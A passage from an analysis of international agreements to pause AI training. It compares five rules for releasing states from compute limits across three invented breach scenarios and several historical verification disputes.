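The differences between the rules are easier to see when each has to deal with the same events. Suppose five states have agreed to keep AI training below a limit, and one of them accuses another of a breakthrough. A released state needs a month to restart. The rules work as follows:

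- **Each party alone:** the accuser can release itself at once.
- **Joint commission:** all five must consent, and the limits stay if they do not.
- **Four-fifths vote:** the five states vote after a month, and four votes release everyone.
- **Independent body:** experts decide within two months and can release everyone, but they need the suspect's permission to inspect its sites.
- **Provisional action with review:** the accuser can raise its own limit at once to the level it believes the suspect has reached. The release ends after 60 days unless an expert panel confirms the claim, and the panel can end it sooner.

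All three cases are invented.

In the hidden-run case, the suspect is secretly training a model above the limit and will finish in four months. The accuser shares satellite pictures and records of chip purchases. The emergency is real, so the only possible error is failing to recognize it.

**The benchmark leap.** The suspect publishes a model whose score on a well-known test has jumped from 40% to 85%. The answers were in the model's training data, as anyone who repeats the test carefully will discover by the third week, so the only possible error is a false alarm.

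An informant tells the accuser that the suspect will have a far superior model in six months. The accuser believes this but will not share the evidence, because that would expose the informant. The informant may be right or wrong.

| Case | Rule | Who acts, and when | Evidence | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden run | Each party alone | The accuser, on day 1 | Its pictures and records | Neither |
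| Hidden run | Joint commission | Nobody | The same, which the suspect disputes | Missed emergency |
| Hidden run | Four-fifths vote | Everyone after a month, if all but the suspect agree | The same | Missed emergency |
| Hidden run | Independent body | Everyone within two months, if the experts are convinced | The same, plus the suspect's refusal to admit inspectors | Missed emergency |
| Hidden run | Provisional action | The accuser, from day 1 to day 60 | The same, which may not satisfy the panel | Missed emergency after day 60 |
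| Benchmark leap | Each party alone | The accuser, on day 1 | The published score | False alarm |
| Benchmark leap | Joint commission | Nobody | The repeated test | Neither |
| Benchmark leap | Four-fifths vote | Nobody | The repeated test | Neither |
| Benchmark leap | Independent body | Nobody | Its own repeat of the test | Neither |
| Benchmark leap | Provisional action | The accuser, from day 1 to week 3 | The published score, then the panel's repeat | Brief false alarm |
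| Secret source | Each party alone | The accuser, on day 1 | The informant | False alarm |
| Secret source | Joint commission | Nobody | The accuser's word | Missed emergency |
| Secret source | Four-fifths vote | Probably nobody | The accuser's word | Missed emergency |
| Secret source | Independent body | Probably nobody | The accuser's word, and any inspection the suspect allows | Missed emergency |
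| Secret source | Provisional action | The accuser, from day 1 to day 60 | The informant, whom the panel cannot question | False alarm before day 60, missed emergency after it |

Every rule gets at least one of the three cases wrong. The joint commission correctly releases nobody after the benchmark leap, but it also releases nobody in the other two cases. The suspect would have voted no even if its score had been genuine.

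The four-fifths vote succeeds with the benchmark leap because it is slow. If the members had voted in the first week, they would all have relied on the same misleading score, and their agreement would have meant little. In the hidden run, a month's delay still leaves enough time, but the suspect votes no, so all four other members must vote yes. In the earlier voting example, all four did so in only 41% of real emergencies.

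The independent body could also act in time in the case of the hidden run. If it decided after two months, the others could resume training after three, a month before the suspect finished. But if the suspect keeps inspectors out, the experts have little information beyond what the accuser gave them. They must either treat the refusal as evidence or leave the limits in place.

When the accuser can act provisionally, a false alarm does little direct harm if the review is faster than the restart. In the benchmark case, the accuser is released from the agreement on the first day but needs a month to restart training, and the panel withdraws the release in the third week. By then the accuser has spent money on preparations but has not trained anything. Other states, however, may have begun preparations of their own.

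In the hidden run, the same rule works at first but then fails. The accuser resumes training after a month, continues for another month and then has to stop because the panel cannot confirm the claim, while the suspect still has two months to finish. The parties could avoid this by extending the release for as long as the suspect refused an inspection. They could instead let three of the four other members extend it, which they would do in 82% of real emergencies if they judged independently.

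The secret source is harder to deal with because either error is possible. A government that acts alone may be relying on someone who is wrong or lying. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States invaded Iraq the following month. The main source for the claim was an Iraqi defector whom American intelligence knew almost entirely through German reports, and who later admitted making the story up.

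Provisional action limits the damage from such a source to 60 days, and the accuser would be training for about 30 of them. If the informant is right, however, the accuser must expose him or stop while the danger is still growing. It might avoid this choice by telling the panel where to look without revealing how it knew. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the agency demanded access. The photographs gave the inspectors a strong case, but North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month.

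### Powerful parties and late evidence

All of these divisions assume that a party will stop when the reviewers tell it to. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim that support for rebels in Nicaragua was collective self-defence, and noted that the United States had not reported its actions to the Security Council. Nicaragua then asked the Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed the resolution. A state with most of the world's advanced chips could also keep training after a panel had ended its provisional release. The other parties could impose sanctions or start racing too, but a better voting rule would not make either response more effective, because that depends on the parties' relative power.

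Evidence that nobody can check in time creates a different problem. If a rival needs *T* months to finish, checking takes *c* months and a restart takes *r*, the check can guide the response only when

*c* + *r* ≤ *T*.

In the hidden run, *T* is four months and *r* is one, which leaves three months for checking. If the rival needed only six weeks, the check would have to finish in about two weeks. Preparation can reduce *r*, but involving more people in the decision usually increases *c*. In Gan's model, *T* also shrinks during a pause, so a review that was quick enough at first might later be too slow. Once no review is quick enough, the outcome depends on whether the agreement lets a party act before anyone has checked its claim.
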